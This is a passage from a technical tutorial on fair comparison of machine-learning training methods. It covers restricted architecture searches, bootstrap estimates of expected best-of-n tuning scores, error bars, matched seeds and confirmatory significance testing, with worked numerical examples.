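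Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning*, compared optimizers on 17 spreadsheet-like data sets. For each optimizer separately, they tuned depth, width and the optimizer's own settings together, with the same budget, usually 100 trials. They then ran each best configuration with ten seeds. Their networks range from a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) to TabM, which trains many MLPs that share most of their weights. The table gives the average percentage improvement over a plain MLP trained with AdamW. "Averaging" means AdamW with a running average of the network's weights.

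| Network | AdamW | AdamW with averaging | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| MLP with feature embeddings | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| TabM without shared weights | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| TabM | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| TabM with feature embeddings | 2.17 | 2.21 | 2.57 |

Which method looks better depends on the network. On the plain MLP, averaging gains twice as much as Muon. On TabM with feature embeddings, averaging gains only 0.04 and Muon gains 0.40. But the same network ranks first and the same network ranks last in all three columns, and only two networks in the middle switch order. A team that had tuned AdamW and then tried Muon only on AdamW's best network would have reached the right conclusion about Muon. The same procedure would have led the team to reject averaging, which helps most on the network where AdamW does worst.

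The extra time the new method needed also varied with the network. Tuning with Muon took 2.98 times as long as with AdamW on the plain MLP, but only 1.18 times as long on TabM. In the running case, a factor of four that the team measured on one architecture may be quite wrong for another.

Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, asked the reverse question, whether a training change that helps one architecture helps another. They tried 38 ways of giving a network's layers different learning rates. Over 738 one-epoch trials, these changes beat a uniform learning rate 18.4% of the time, ranging from 0% on some architectures to 88.6% on another. For pairs of architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the rankings of the 38 changes had an average correlation of 0.463, which is moderate and well below the near-perfect agreement in the adversarial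 training study. One epoch is very short, so some of the disagreement may disappear in longer runs.

They also tried to predict which architectures would be most sensitive to the learning rate, using size, depth, type of normalization and accuracy under the uniform rate. None of these predicted it. Because a high baseline score was not a reliable guide to how an architecture would respond, they could find out only by running it.

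### Published comparisons that reused the baseline's architecture

The SimCLR paper, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), is similar to the running case. It compares supervised training with SimCLR, which trains a network without labels by teaching it to match two altered copies of the same image. Both methods used identical ResNets, a family of networks that researchers had developed for supervised classification.

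| Network | Supervised | SimCLR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | 78.3% | 76.5% | 1.8 |

Using the same architectures and training settings for two methods can hurt either one. Widening the network raised the supervised baseline's ImageNet accuracy by 2.0 points and SimCLR's by 7.2, so a comparison on only the standard ResNet-50 would have made SimCLR look much further behind than it was on the wider network. The scores don't show whether a network designed for SimCLR would have closed the remaining gap. The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage, because the supervised networks used the same strong image alterations and 1,000 epochs of training as SimCLR, which may not suit supervised training.

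A second label-free method, SwAV, came out the same year. Its paper, *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020), acknowledged that existing architectures were designed for supervised tasks and that a search without labels might not find the same ones.

Girish and colleagues trained 116 variants of two network families with SimCLR's objective and tested each on 11 data sets. Among the ResNet variants, the ranking on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking on CIFAR-100 but −0.29 with the ranking on a set of car photographs. This is good evidence that no one architecture is best for every data set, but it isn't evidence about training methods, because all 116 networks were trained with the same one. Girish and colleagues also searched for architectures using the label-free objective and found networks that beat standard ones of similar size,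 but a search using labels might have found such networks too.

### Narrowing the search with a method's own trials

Restricting a search to promising regions isn't a mistake in itself. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) did it in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, a benchmark of 15 optimizers on eight tasks. In their largest budget, each optimizer got 75 runs. The first 50 came from wide ranges. For the last 25, they shrank the ranges until they just contained the best ten (20%) of the first 50 configurations, separately for each optimizer, task and learning rate schedule.

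The numbers are almost the same as in the running case, with 25 runs guided by the ten best of an earlier search. But each optimizer's last 25 runs followed its own earlier results, not a competitor's, so the narrowed region suited the method that would use it. All 75 runs counted toward the optimizer's budget. The study also kept the network fixed on each task and narrowed only the optimizers' settings.

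They narrowed ranges instead of listing configurations, which is useful because the ranges shrink a lot only for hyperparameters that matter. If a hyperparameter doesn't matter, the ten best values are scattered at random, and the range that contains them covers on average 9/11, or 82%, of the original. A team that wants to reuse its baseline's results could do the same with depth and width, so that the new method could also try networks in between the ten best. In the worked table, though, a range from M to L would still leave out XL.

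Schmidt and colleagues tuned with one seed and then ran each winning configuration with ten seeds. They acknowledged that this sometimes picked a configuration that had scored well on a lucky seed but did worse on average. They accepted this because a method that needs ten seeds per configuration to tune would be impractical.

### Remedies, cheapest first

The remedy that takes the least compute is to run both methods on the same restricted set of architectures with equal numbers of new trials. In the running example, the new method already has its 25 runs, so the team needs 25 new baseline runs on the ten architectures, which take 25 units of compute. The baseline's lucky scores from the original search then no longer count. If the claim is about equal compute, the baseline should get 100 new runs instead. Either way, both methods benefit equally from the earlier search.

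The new baseline runs matter because an old score can be too high or too low. Vysyaraju and colleagues had a language model edit the training code of existing networks, and compared the results with accuracies stored in a public collection. Some edits seemed to gain 9.0 points. When they retrained the original networks, the edited versions were 3.9 points worse. The stored scores for those networks were 12.8 points too low, and selecting the largest apparent gains had picked out the networks with such errors. In the running case, the old scores are biased upward instead, because the team selected the architectures for their high baseline scores.

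Each method's training hyperparameters also need tuning separately on each architecture. Akhtar and colleagues found that AdamW's best learning rate was 0.001 on their smaller language model and 0.0003 on the larger one, while Muon's was 0.01 on both. With only two or three runs per architecture, a team could easily miss the best value, so it may do better with five architectures and five runs on each.

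Giving both methods equal trials on the restricted set does not correct for interaction between method and architecture. In the worked table, the baseline still wins by 1 point when both methods run only on M.

With somewhat more compute, the team can add randomly drawn architectures. Five of them, with two runs per method on each, take 10 + 40 = 50 units. Suppose the team in the worked table starts from M and adds one of the other three at random. If it draws S, the new method still loses by 1. If it draws L, the new method wins by 1, and if it draws XL, it wins by 3. Even when the random architectures don't include the best one for the new method, they show whether its advantage changes away from the baseline's best architectures. If the new method does relatively better on the random ones, an interaction between method and architecture is probably making it look worse on the baseline's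 best. Five random draws have only a 41% chance of including one of the new method's best 10%, so a negative result is weak evidence.

A more reliable approach is to pick the best architectures for each method and then run both methods on all of them. In the worked table, picking one architecture per method gives M for the baseline and XL for the new method.

| | M | XL |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84 | 78 |
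| New method | 83 | 87 |

The new method's best score is 87 and the baseline's is 84, so the new method leads by 3 points, as it did in the full space. The comparison now treats the two methods equally, because each was run on its own best architecture and on the other's. The table also shows that the effect of architecture depends on the method, since moving from M to XL lowers the baseline's score by 6 points and raises the new method's by 4.

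The team must first search the full space with the new method to find its best architectures. A search of 25 trials takes 100 units. If the team then picks five architectures from each method's search and runs both methods twice on all ten, the baseline runs take 20 units and the new method's take 80, bringing the total to 200. The new method's picks will be less reliable than the baseline's because they rest on a quarter as many trials. A team that hasn't yet used its 100 units on the restricted search could use them for the full search instead.

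Of these options, searching the full space for both methods on a smaller task takes the most compute. If each run takes a third of the usual compute, 100 trials of each method take about 167 units, roughly 33 for the baseline and 133 for the new method. Running the nominees on the full task takes another 100. The total of about 267 units is still much less than the 400 that 100 full-size trials of the new method would take. Gorishniy and colleagues could search the full space directly because networks for tabular data are small.

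Rankings on the smaller task may not carry over to the full one. Zela and colleagues measured this for training time, in a search over ten architecture and seven training hyperparameters. The rank correlation between the configurations' errors at the shorter and longer training times was 0.86 to 0.88 when training time tripled, and 0.31 or 0.64 when it rose ninefold, depending on the starting point. Between runs of 400 seconds and runs of three hours, a 27-fold difference, it was 0.05. The last figure probably exaggerates the problem, because they gave long runs mostly to configurations that had done well in short ones, and correlations are weaker among the best. Still, a task a third of the size looks much safer than one a tenth of the size.

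Vysyaraju and colleagues had similar results with learning rate changes. They screened the changes for one epoch, then reran the best, the worst and a random one for ten epochs. The order stayed the same on five of the six architectures, but the average gain over the uniform rate fell from +1.9 points to −2.6. A smaller task can help choose which architectures to try, but the team should measure the size of the gap on the full task.

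### Wording a conclusion about the restricted set

If the team doesn't have the compute to go beyond the restricted set, it can still report a useful result, as long as it states which architectures it used and how it chose them. After the remedy that takes the least compute, the team could report a win as "On the ten architectures that scored best for the baseline in a 100-trial search, the new method had higher accuracy than the baseline when each got 25 new trials." A reader can see from this that the architectures came from the baseline's search and that the result doesn't show how easily the new method finds good architectures by itself.

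A win that holds up on new runs is also evidence about the full space, because the new method's best possible score there is at least as high as its best on the ten architectures. To conclude that the new method beats the baseline in the full space, the team also has to assume that the baseline's 100 trials came close to its best possible score.

A loss supports much less than a win. It doesn't show that the new method is worse than the baseline, because in the worked table a method that was 3 points better lost by 1. The team can write, "The new method did not beat the baseline on architectures chosen for the baseline, and we did not test it on others." If the new method was closing the gap on the largest or smallest of the ten architectures, the team should also report that, because it suggests which architectures to try next.

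## Repeating the search by bootstrap

The team in the running case ran each of its searches once. Another random search, whether 100 trials of the baseline or 25 of the new method, would try different configurations and end with a different best score. Repeating both searches many times would show how much the comparison depends on luck, but each repeat would take another 200 units of compute. The bootstrap is a substitute that needs less compute because it resamples the trials the team already has.

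### Treating one set of trials as many searches

A team that has run B random-search trials can use their scores to estimate how well a search of n trials would do. It draws n of the B scores at random with replacement, records the best one, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the recorded scores estimates the expected best-of-n score, and their spread shows how much one search of n trials is likely to differ from another. Doing this for every n from 1 to B gives a curve of score against tuning budget without any new training.

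This works because random-search trials are independent draws from one distribution, so n trials picked at random from a large set resemble a fresh search of n trials. However, the team can draw the same trial twice, and a repeated trial can't improve the best score, so a resampled search is effectively somewhat smaller than a fresh one. On average, 100 draws from 100 trials contain about 63 different trials, and 25 draws from 25 contain about 16. The problem almost disappears when n is much smaller than B. For example, 25 draws from 500 trials contain about 24 different ones.

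### From image generators to web agents

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) made influential early use of the bootstrap to compare generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They trained seven kinds of GAN on four image data sets, with 100 random configurations of each kind per data set. For each budget, they drew 5,000 resamples from the 100 runs and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the lowest FID, an image-quality measure where lower is better.

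No GAN was clearly best, and a worse one with a large budget could beat a better one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues concluded that the lowest FID by itself is meaningless and that researchers should compare its distribution at a fixed budget. Their curves are probably somewhat too good, because they chose models by comparing generated images with the test set.

Choi and colleagues reduced the number of duplicate trials in each bootstrap sample by running more trials than the search they wanted to describe. They ran 500 trials to estimate the outcome of a 100-trial search, and 250 for a 50-trial search. A draw of 100 from 500 contains about 91 different trials. They took 100 bootstrap samples and reported the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Only about five samples lie beyond each percentile, so the ends of the error bars are rough. Taking more samples would have required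 almost no extra compute.

Their search was also quasi-random, meaning it spread the configurations evenly over the space instead of drawing them independently. Bootstrap samples have more clumps and gaps than a real search of this kind, so the error bars may be slightly too wide.

Another option is to shuffle the trials, which avoids repeats. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, ran about 400 random-search trials of each model on each data set. They put the trials in a random order, took the first n, chose the best on validation data and recorded its test score. They did this for 15 random orders and plotted the average, with a band from the lowest score to the highest. Tree-based models were ahead of neural networks at every budget.

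The band always narrows at large budgets, regardless of the data. When n reaches the total number of trials, all 15 orders contain the same trials and so give the same score, although two real searches of 400 trials would differ. The regret curves that Akhtar and colleagues made by shuffling 23 configurations have the same property.

Grinsztajn and colleagues always put each model's default hyperparameters first in the order. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) similarly simulated a practitioner who uses part of the budget on settings from recent papers and the rest on new ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 repeats. This is realistic, since few people start without any known settings. But the curve then begins with settings that someone else may have tuned, and the budget on the horizontal axis doesn't include the trials used to tune them.

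In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap to compare values of individual hyperparameters. They trained a language model to operate websites, first by having it imitate a larger model and then by reinforcement learning, in which it learned from its own successes and failures. They ran 1,370 configurations that varied ten hyperparameters. To test a new value of one hyperparameter fairly, they would have had to retune the others, which would have taken too much compute.

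Instead, they drew 1,000 resamples of the runs. In each resample, they recorded the best score for each value of a hyperparameter and which value scored highest. A decoding temperature (which sets how random the model's output is) of 0.25 consistently did best. The best discount rate (which sets how much later rewards count) was above 0.9 for models with little or no imitation training and about 0.5 for those with a lot.

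The random search had tried some values more often than others, and a value with more runs has more chances to produce the best run. Vattikonda and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each run by one divided by the number of runs with the same value. This equalizes the expected number of draws for each value but not the number of different runs drawn. Suppose two values are equally good, 900 runs used one and 100 used the other, and each resample has 1,000 draws. Without weights, the common value produces the best run about 90% of the time. With weights, each value gets about 500 draws, but these include about 384 different runs of the common value and 99 of the rare one, so the common value still produces the best run about 80% of the time. Drawing 100 different runs of each value would reduce this to 50%.

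### Calculating the average without resampling

As the number of resamples grows, the average best score approaches a fixed value that a formula gives directly. *Show Your Work* derives this formula from the rule that the best of n independent trials is at most v with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The formula estimates the unknown P(V ≤ v) as the fraction of the B observed scores that are at most v.

Sort the scores from lowest to highest as x₁, x₂, …, x_B. One random draw is at most xᵢ with probability i/B, and all n draws are with probability (i/B)ⁿ. The best of the n draws is therefore exactly xᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ. The estimate is the average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities:

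Σ xᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ]

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator, because it puts the observed distribution in place of the true one. If five trials scored 70, 72, 75, 76 and 80, the weights for n = 2 are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. The expected best of two trials is

(70·1 + 72·3 + 75·5 + 76·7 + 80·9) / 25 = 76.52.

The same weights give the standard deviation of the best score, which is 3.0 here. With 100 resamples, the bootstrap average would typically differ from 76.52 by about 0.3, and with 5,000 by about 0.04. The formula removes this error, but not the error from having only five trials.

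Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) published the same weights a year earlier in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*. They ranked the trials by validation score and averaged the test scores with these weights. The weighted average estimates the test score of the model that a search of n trials would select, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

*Show Your Work* applies the formula to grading the sentiment of film reviews, with 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple linear method, and a convolutional network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the network did with more. A reader can also use the curve to estimate how much tuning went into a published score. For example, the network would need about 16 trials to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%. For one published result, the estimate was about 18 GPU-days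 of tuning, which the original paper hadn't reported.

When trials take different amounts of time, the horizontal axis can show time instead. *Show Your Work* multiplies n by each method's average training time to compare three ways of representing words in a classifier. Simple word vectors did best with less than 2 hours of tuning, features from a pretrained language model did best between about 6 hours and a day, and fine-tuning that model did best at 10 days. The team in the running case could likewise plot its curves against units of compute.

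### Two other ways to count

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the plug-in estimator is biased downward (too low on average) for any n above 1 unless all trials score the same. The bias arises because the estimator averages over draws with and without repeated trials. A draw of n different trials is equivalent to a real search of n trials, so its best score is correct on average, but a draw with repeats contains fewer than n different trials, so its best score is too low on average.

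Their alternative averages the best score over every set of n different trials. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the weight on xᵢ is

[C(i, n) − C(i−1, n)] / C(B, n).

For the five scores and n = 2, there are ten pairs. The score 80 is the best in four of them, 76 in three, 75 in two and 72 in one. The estimate is (80·4 + 76·3 + 75·2 + 72·1) / 10 = 77.0. This estimator is unbiased.

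Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, showed that the two estimators differ in how they count. The plug-in estimator counts ordered draws with repeats allowed, so drawing 70 then 80 is different from drawing 80 then 70. The unbiased estimator counts unordered sets without repeats. Counting ordered draws without repeats gives the unbiased estimator again, but counting unordered draws with repeats gives a new one. Such a collection is a multiset, and the weight on xᵢ is

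[C(i+n−1, n) − C(i+n−2, n)] / C(B+n−1, n).

For n = 2, the five scores form 15 multisets, and the weights 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 give an estimate of 76.2. Repeats make up 5 of the 15 multisets but only 5 of the 25 ordered draws, so the multiset estimate is even lower than the plug-in estimate. The table gives all three estimates for the same five scores.

| n | Plug-in | Unbiased | Multiset |
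|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| 2 | 76.52 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 77.9 |

At n = 1, all three give the mean of the scores. At n = 5, the unbiased estimator gives the highest observed score, because there is only one set of five different trials.

### The dispute over bias

Tang and colleagues argue that the downward bias can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They simulated searches from smooth distributions fitted to real tuning results, so they knew the true expected best scores. One pair came from two networks that classify news articles, a simple multilayer perceptron and an LSTM, which reads the words in order and was harder to tune but better once tuned. With B = 25 and n from 20 to 25, the plug-in estimates on average put the perceptron ahead, although the LSTM was truly better.

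Dodge and colleagues replied that an estimator's error depends on its variance as well as its bias. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so an unbiased estimator with high variance can have a larger error than a biased one with low variance. They simulated searches of 30 trials, with scores drawn from a bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.07. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance, the multiset estimator had the lowest variance, and the plug-in estimator had the lowest mean squared error.

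They also compared a convolutional network with a simpler linear model, using 100 real trials of each. The network had the higher expected score at every budget. They then drew smaller searches of 15 to 30 trials from each set, 50,000 times for each size, and checked how often each estimator ranked the linear model higher. They found this error more often with the unbiased estimator than with the other two, and they recommend the plug-in estimator.

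That simulation used n = B, where the unbiased estimator is the best observed score and the plug-in estimator averages over the top few. The result is therefore partly evidence against comparing two best scores directly. It also depends on the distribution of scores. If scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and n = B = 25, I calculate a mean squared error of about 0.0014 for the unbiased estimator and 0.0019 for the plug-in one, which reverses the order.

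Both sides gave the two models the same number of trials, but the running case has unequal numbers. Suppose the new method is identical to the baseline, its 25 trials also come from the full search space, and scores are normally distributed. The true expected best of 25 trials is then 1.97 standard deviations above the mean for both. The plug-in estimate averages about 1.91 for the baseline, whose 25 draws come from 100 trials and include about 22 different ones. It averages about 1.76 for the new method, whose 25 draws include only about 16 different trials. The new method would look 0.15 standard deviations worse because it had fewer trials to resample.

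At equal compute, the plug-in estimate is about 0.17 too low for the baseline (n = 100) and about 0.20 too low for the new method (n = 25), so the biases nearly cancel. The team could use the plug-in estimator to compare the methods at equal compute and the unbiased estimator to compare them at equal numbers of trials. When n is a small fraction of B for both methods, the choice of estimator makes little difference.

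### Budgets larger than the data

Resampling 25 trials cannot show what the new method would reach with 100. The unbiased estimator doesn't exist for n above B, because there aren't n different trials to choose from. The plug-in formula still gives an estimate, but as n grows, that estimate only approaches the best observed score and never exceeds it. For this reason, *Show Your Work* makes no claim about budgets beyond B.

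To predict the best score from more trials than it ran, a team has to assume a shape for the distribution. For a normal distribution, Bajgar and colleagues give the expected best as the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation, where the constant is 1.54 for ten trials. The five scores above have a mean of 74.6 and a standard deviation of 3.85, so the formula predicts 80.5 for the best of ten trials, which is higher than any of the five. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the assumed shape of the upper tail, where the team has the fewest trials. If many runs diverge, their low scores also inflate the standard deviation and push the prediction up.

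### Error bars that are too narrow

A curve of best scores can have two kinds of error bar, and papers don't always make clear which one they show. One describes how much the best score varies from one search of n trials to another. The other describes how uncertain the average best score is, given that the team has only B trials. To get the second kind, the team redraws B trials with replacement from the original B, calculates the expected best-of-n score from the redrawn set, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

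Tang and colleagues tested these intervals in simulations with B = 50, building 1,000 intervals at each n with 5,000 resamples per interval. By n = 20, only about 70% of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

A bootstrap sample can't contain a score better than the best one observed. Suppose that the best of a team's trials beats 99% of the search space. A fresh search of n trials would stay at or below that score only 37% of the time when n is 100, and less than 1% of the time when n is 500. Tang and colleagues prove that this mismatch between resampled and fresh searches approaches its maximum exponentially quickly as n and B grow, unless the trials include the best possible score.

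When n = B = 100, the resampled best is the top observed score about 63% of the time, the second-best about 23% and the third-best about 9%, so three trials account for about 95% of the distribution. Smoothing the scores is a partial remedy. Bajgar and colleagues added a little random variation to each resampled score when they estimated intervals for the best single result, because the plain bootstrap reused too few values. Smoothing fills the gaps between the top scores, but the result then depends on the amount of smoothing.

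In the running case, the comparison at 100 units is at the far end of both curves, where the intervals are least reliable. At 40 units, the team would resample 40 of the baseline's 100 trials and 10 of the new method's 25. The intervals would still be too narrow, but less so than at 100 units.

### Searches that learn from earlier trials

The bootstrap assumes that trials are independent, but in an adaptive search, later trials build on the results of earlier ones and are usually better. If a team resamples 5 trials from an adaptive search of 100, it will often draw late trials that a search of 5 would be unlikely to find, so the estimated score at small budgets will be too high.

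Bajgar and colleagues say that their method suits random search but not more advanced tuning methods, which they leave to future work. A team can plot the best score so far after each trial of an adaptive search, but a single search gives no error bars. To get them, the team has to repeat the whole search from the start several times and resample the completed searches instead of the trials.

The same applies to a search that narrows its ranges partway through, as when Schmidt and colleagues chose the last 25 configurations based on the best of the first 50. Resampling all 75 together would treat the last 25 as if a random search could have found them at the start.

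### Resampling a restricted search

The new method's 25 trials in the running case aren't independent of the baseline's search either, because the baseline's results determined which ten architectures they used. If the team resamples only the 25 trials, it treats those ten as fixed. Another baseline search would have picked a different ten, and the new method might have done better or worse on them. A bootstrap that includes this uncertainty has to repeat the selection in every round:

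1. Draw 100 of the baseline's trials with replacement, and record the best score.
2. Find the ten best architectures in this draw.
3. Draw 25 of the new method's runs on those ten architectures, and record the best score.
4. Subtract the baseline's score from the new method's.

The spread of the differences over thousands of rounds includes variation from both the selection and the final trials. In each round, the team has to use the same draw for the baseline's best score and for the choice of architectures, because both came from the same search in the real experiment.

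Step 3 is difficult because the new method has no runs on architectures ranked below 10th. A draw of 100 trials from 100, with replacement, includes any given trial 63% of the time, so the ten best architectures in a draw extend to about 16th place in the original ranking on average. To cover about 99% of the rounds, the team would need results for the new method on roughly the top 25 architectures. Two runs on each of the 15 missing architectures would add 30 runs, or 120 units of compute.

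Simulating a tighter restriction takes less compute. With results on ten architectures, the team can repeat the procedure using only the best four in each draw, and about 97% of rounds will need no architecture ranked below 10th. The result applies to a search restricted to four architectures instead of ten, but it gives some idea of how much the selection matters.

Resampling only the final trials can make the new method's advantage look more secure than it is. Suppose the new method did much better on one of the ten architectures than on the rest, and that architecture got three of the 25 runs. Resampling only the 25 runs leaves out all three just 4% of the time. When the team also redraws the baseline's trials, the architecture is missing from 37% of the rounds, and in those rounds the new method has to win on another architecture.

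Even the full procedure treats the baseline's 100 architectures as the whole search space. A real repeat of the search would draw 100 other architectures, some of which might suit the new method better than any of the original 100.

### Repeating the search for real

Researchers with enough compute can repeat the search itself. Under Dahl and colleagues' rules for the AlgoPerf benchmark, a method that needs tuning gets 20 quasi-random trials on each workload (a data set with its model and target score). The benchmark runs five independent searches of this kind, for 100 trials per workload. In each search, it picks the trial that reached the validation target fastest and records how long that trial took to reach the test target. The workload's score is the median of the five times, which is meant to represent what a typical user would get.

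If the trials were independent, a team could also pool all 100 and calculate the expected best of 20 with the unbiased estimator. This average would vary less than the average of five separate searches, because it uses every possible set of 20 trials instead of only five. However, separate searches remain valid when the search is quasi-random or adaptive. They also show the variation between real searches directly, though five searches give only a rough idea of it.

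In the running case, repeating both searches five times would take 1,000 units, while the bootstrap would take none. Each repeat would have to cover the whole sequence, including the baseline search that picks the architectures. Running five new sets of 25 trials on the original ten architectures would keep the choice of architectures fixed, as resampling only the final trials does.

### What the error bars include

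An error bar covers only the kind of luck that the researcher redraws. The table lists four kinds.

| What the researcher redraws | Variation it measures | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Which configurations the search happened to try, mixed with the luck of each run | The validation data and the tasks |
| Seeds | Differences between runs of one configuration | The configuration |
| Data splits | Which examples went into training and which into validation | The tasks |
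| Data sets | Whether the result holds on other tasks | The type of task |

Redrawing trials does not remove selection noise. The bootstrap curve describes the best validation score from a search of n trials, not how good the selected model is, so it rises with n even when every configuration is equally good.

Lucic and colleagues trained each selected model 50 times with different seeds to see how much the seed mattered. Most models were fairly stable, but LSGAN had a mean FID of 87.1 on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 47.5. Under AlgoPerf's rules for methods that need no tuning, the five studies also differ only in their seeds, because each study is a single run.

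Changing only the random seed can produce differences as large as those between published methods. Bajgar and colleagues trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times with fixed hyperparameters. The middle half of the test accuracies spanned 0.98 points for the image classifier and 1.20 for the reading model. The median gaps between successive published results on the same two data sets were 0.86 and 1.15 points. When they varied the reading model's hyperparameters at random, the middle half of its scores spanned 2.9 points.

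Validation scores were much more useful for choosing hyperparameters than for choosing seeds. For the reading model, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.83 when the hyperparameters varied and 0.18 when only the seed varied. For the image classifier with fixed hyperparameters, it was 0.10. At such low correlations, choosing the best of ten seeds by validation score would raise the expected test score by less than a third of a standard deviation, compared with about 1.3 standard deviations for the best of ten configurations.

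Data splits matter when the validation set is small. A configuration that happens to suit the validation examples will keep winning in every resample, because the examples never change. To measure the effect of the split, a team has to divide the data again and retrain, which takes as much compute as a new search. Resampling data sets takes no new runs if the team already has results on many of them, and it can matter more than anything else. In the study of policy learning by Omi and colleagues, resampling data sets sometimes changed the overall winner.

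## Confirming the result and reporting it

After both searches, the team in the running case has a top-scoring configuration for each method, but picking the highest of many noisy scores has inflated both. In the last stage, the team therefore measures the two configurations again, with new runs and on data not used in either search.

### Freezing the configurations

The team first writes down everything it might otherwise adjust later: the two configurations, the training length, the metric, the seeds, the number of runs and how it will handle crashed runs. It should also choose the statistical test at this point. Eimer and colleagues warn against testing subsets of the data after a disappointing overall result, since 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one "significant" result by chance, on average.

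The best trial of each search isn't always the right one to freeze, because the seed can matter about as much as the configuration near the top of a search, as in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. The team could rerun the best three configurations of each method with two new seeds, still on validation data, and freeze the one with the best average for each method. This takes 30 units of compute, 6 for the baseline and 24 for the new method.

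A search that always uses the same seed carries a similar risk, because it can settle on a configuration that works well only with that seed. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) tested this with SMAC, a program that tunes other programs. The configurations SMAC selected did better on 1,000 new seeds when it had tried each configuration with 10 or 100 seeds rather than one. The standard version of SMAC, which varies the number of seeds per configuration, was fast and did best on the new seeds.

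Rerunning the frozen configurations gives a fair estimate of their performance, but they may not be the best ones. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this point about the common procedure of selecting a configuration using 10 runs of each candidate and then evaluating the winner with 100. The 100 runs measure the winner accurately, but if the selection picked the wrong configuration, we learn little from them about the best one.

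### New seeds, matched across the methods

The team then trains both frozen configurations with the same seeds, none of which it used in the search. For each seed, it subtracts the baseline's score from the new method's.

The purpose of matching is to cancel luck that affects both methods. If X and Y are the two scores,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

so the difference varies less when the scores tend to rise and fall together. In *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), each run sets its seed once, before it creates the model or loads the data, so methods with the same seed share their initial weights and data order. In the running case, the two winners may have different architectures, so they can't start from the same weights. If their batch sizes also differ, the seed may give them little in common.

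Matching seeds doesn't always help, even when the networks are the same. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, report correlations between same-seed scores from −0.51 to +0.80 over six comparisons, though some of these are rough because they come from only five pairs. When the correlation is negative, the difference varies more than it would with unrelated seeds, so an interval computed as if the runs were independent is too narrow. A team that matches its seeds should analyze the paired differences whether the correlation is positive or negative.

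### Opening the test data once

After all the runs finish, the team scores every model on the test data in one pass and reports all the scores. If the team then changes a configuration because it dislikes the result, it has used the test set as validation data and needs a new test set.

Scoring the same models on several test sets doesn't create more independent runs, so five pairs of models scored on three test sets still count as five pairs. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) treats the matched seed as the unit of the experiment. It evaluates each search result on two sets of texts, but doesn't count these as two repetitions of the search.

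### A worked example with five seeds

Suppose the new method's accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points, is +0.4, +0.1, −0.2, +0.5 and +0.2. The mean difference is +0.2. The deviations from the mean are 0.2, −0.1, −0.4, 0.3 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.30. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.075, so the standard deviation s is 0.274. The 95% interval for the mean is

mean ± t · s/√n = 0.2 ± 2.776 · 0.274/√5 = 0.2 ± 0.34,

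or −0.14 to +0.54. The factor t is 2.776 for five differences and gets smaller as the number of pairs grows.

The team can write: "With these two configurations on this data set, the new method averaged 0.2 points higher over five matched seeds (95% interval −0.14 to +0.54)." The interval includes both zero and a gain of half a point, so the team can't claim either that the new method is better or that the methods perform equally. The result also doesn't show how the methods would compare on other data sets or what another search would have found.

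With a single seed, the team might have reported anything from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.5. The sign of a difference can depend on the seed in real experiments too. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compares rules for choosing the hyperparameters of models that will be used on data from a new source. Across five matched seeds, the difference between a new rule's choice and the standard rule's choice changed sign in 10 of 12 tasks for one new rule and in 11 of 14 for another.

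*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) proposes reporting the probability that one method beats the other in a paired run. Here the new method won four of five pairs, or 80%. The exact 95% interval for that probability runs from 28% to 99%, so five pairs are too few to show which method is better by this measure either.

### How many pairs to run

A sign-flip test gives a p-value without assuming the differences are normally distributed. If the methods are equally good, each difference was as likely to be negative as positive. Five differences have 32 possible combinations of signs, and 8 of them give a mean at least 0.2 away from zero, so p = 8/32 = 0.25. Even if all five differences had been positive, p would have been 2/32 = 0.0625, so with five seeds this test can never reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the gain.

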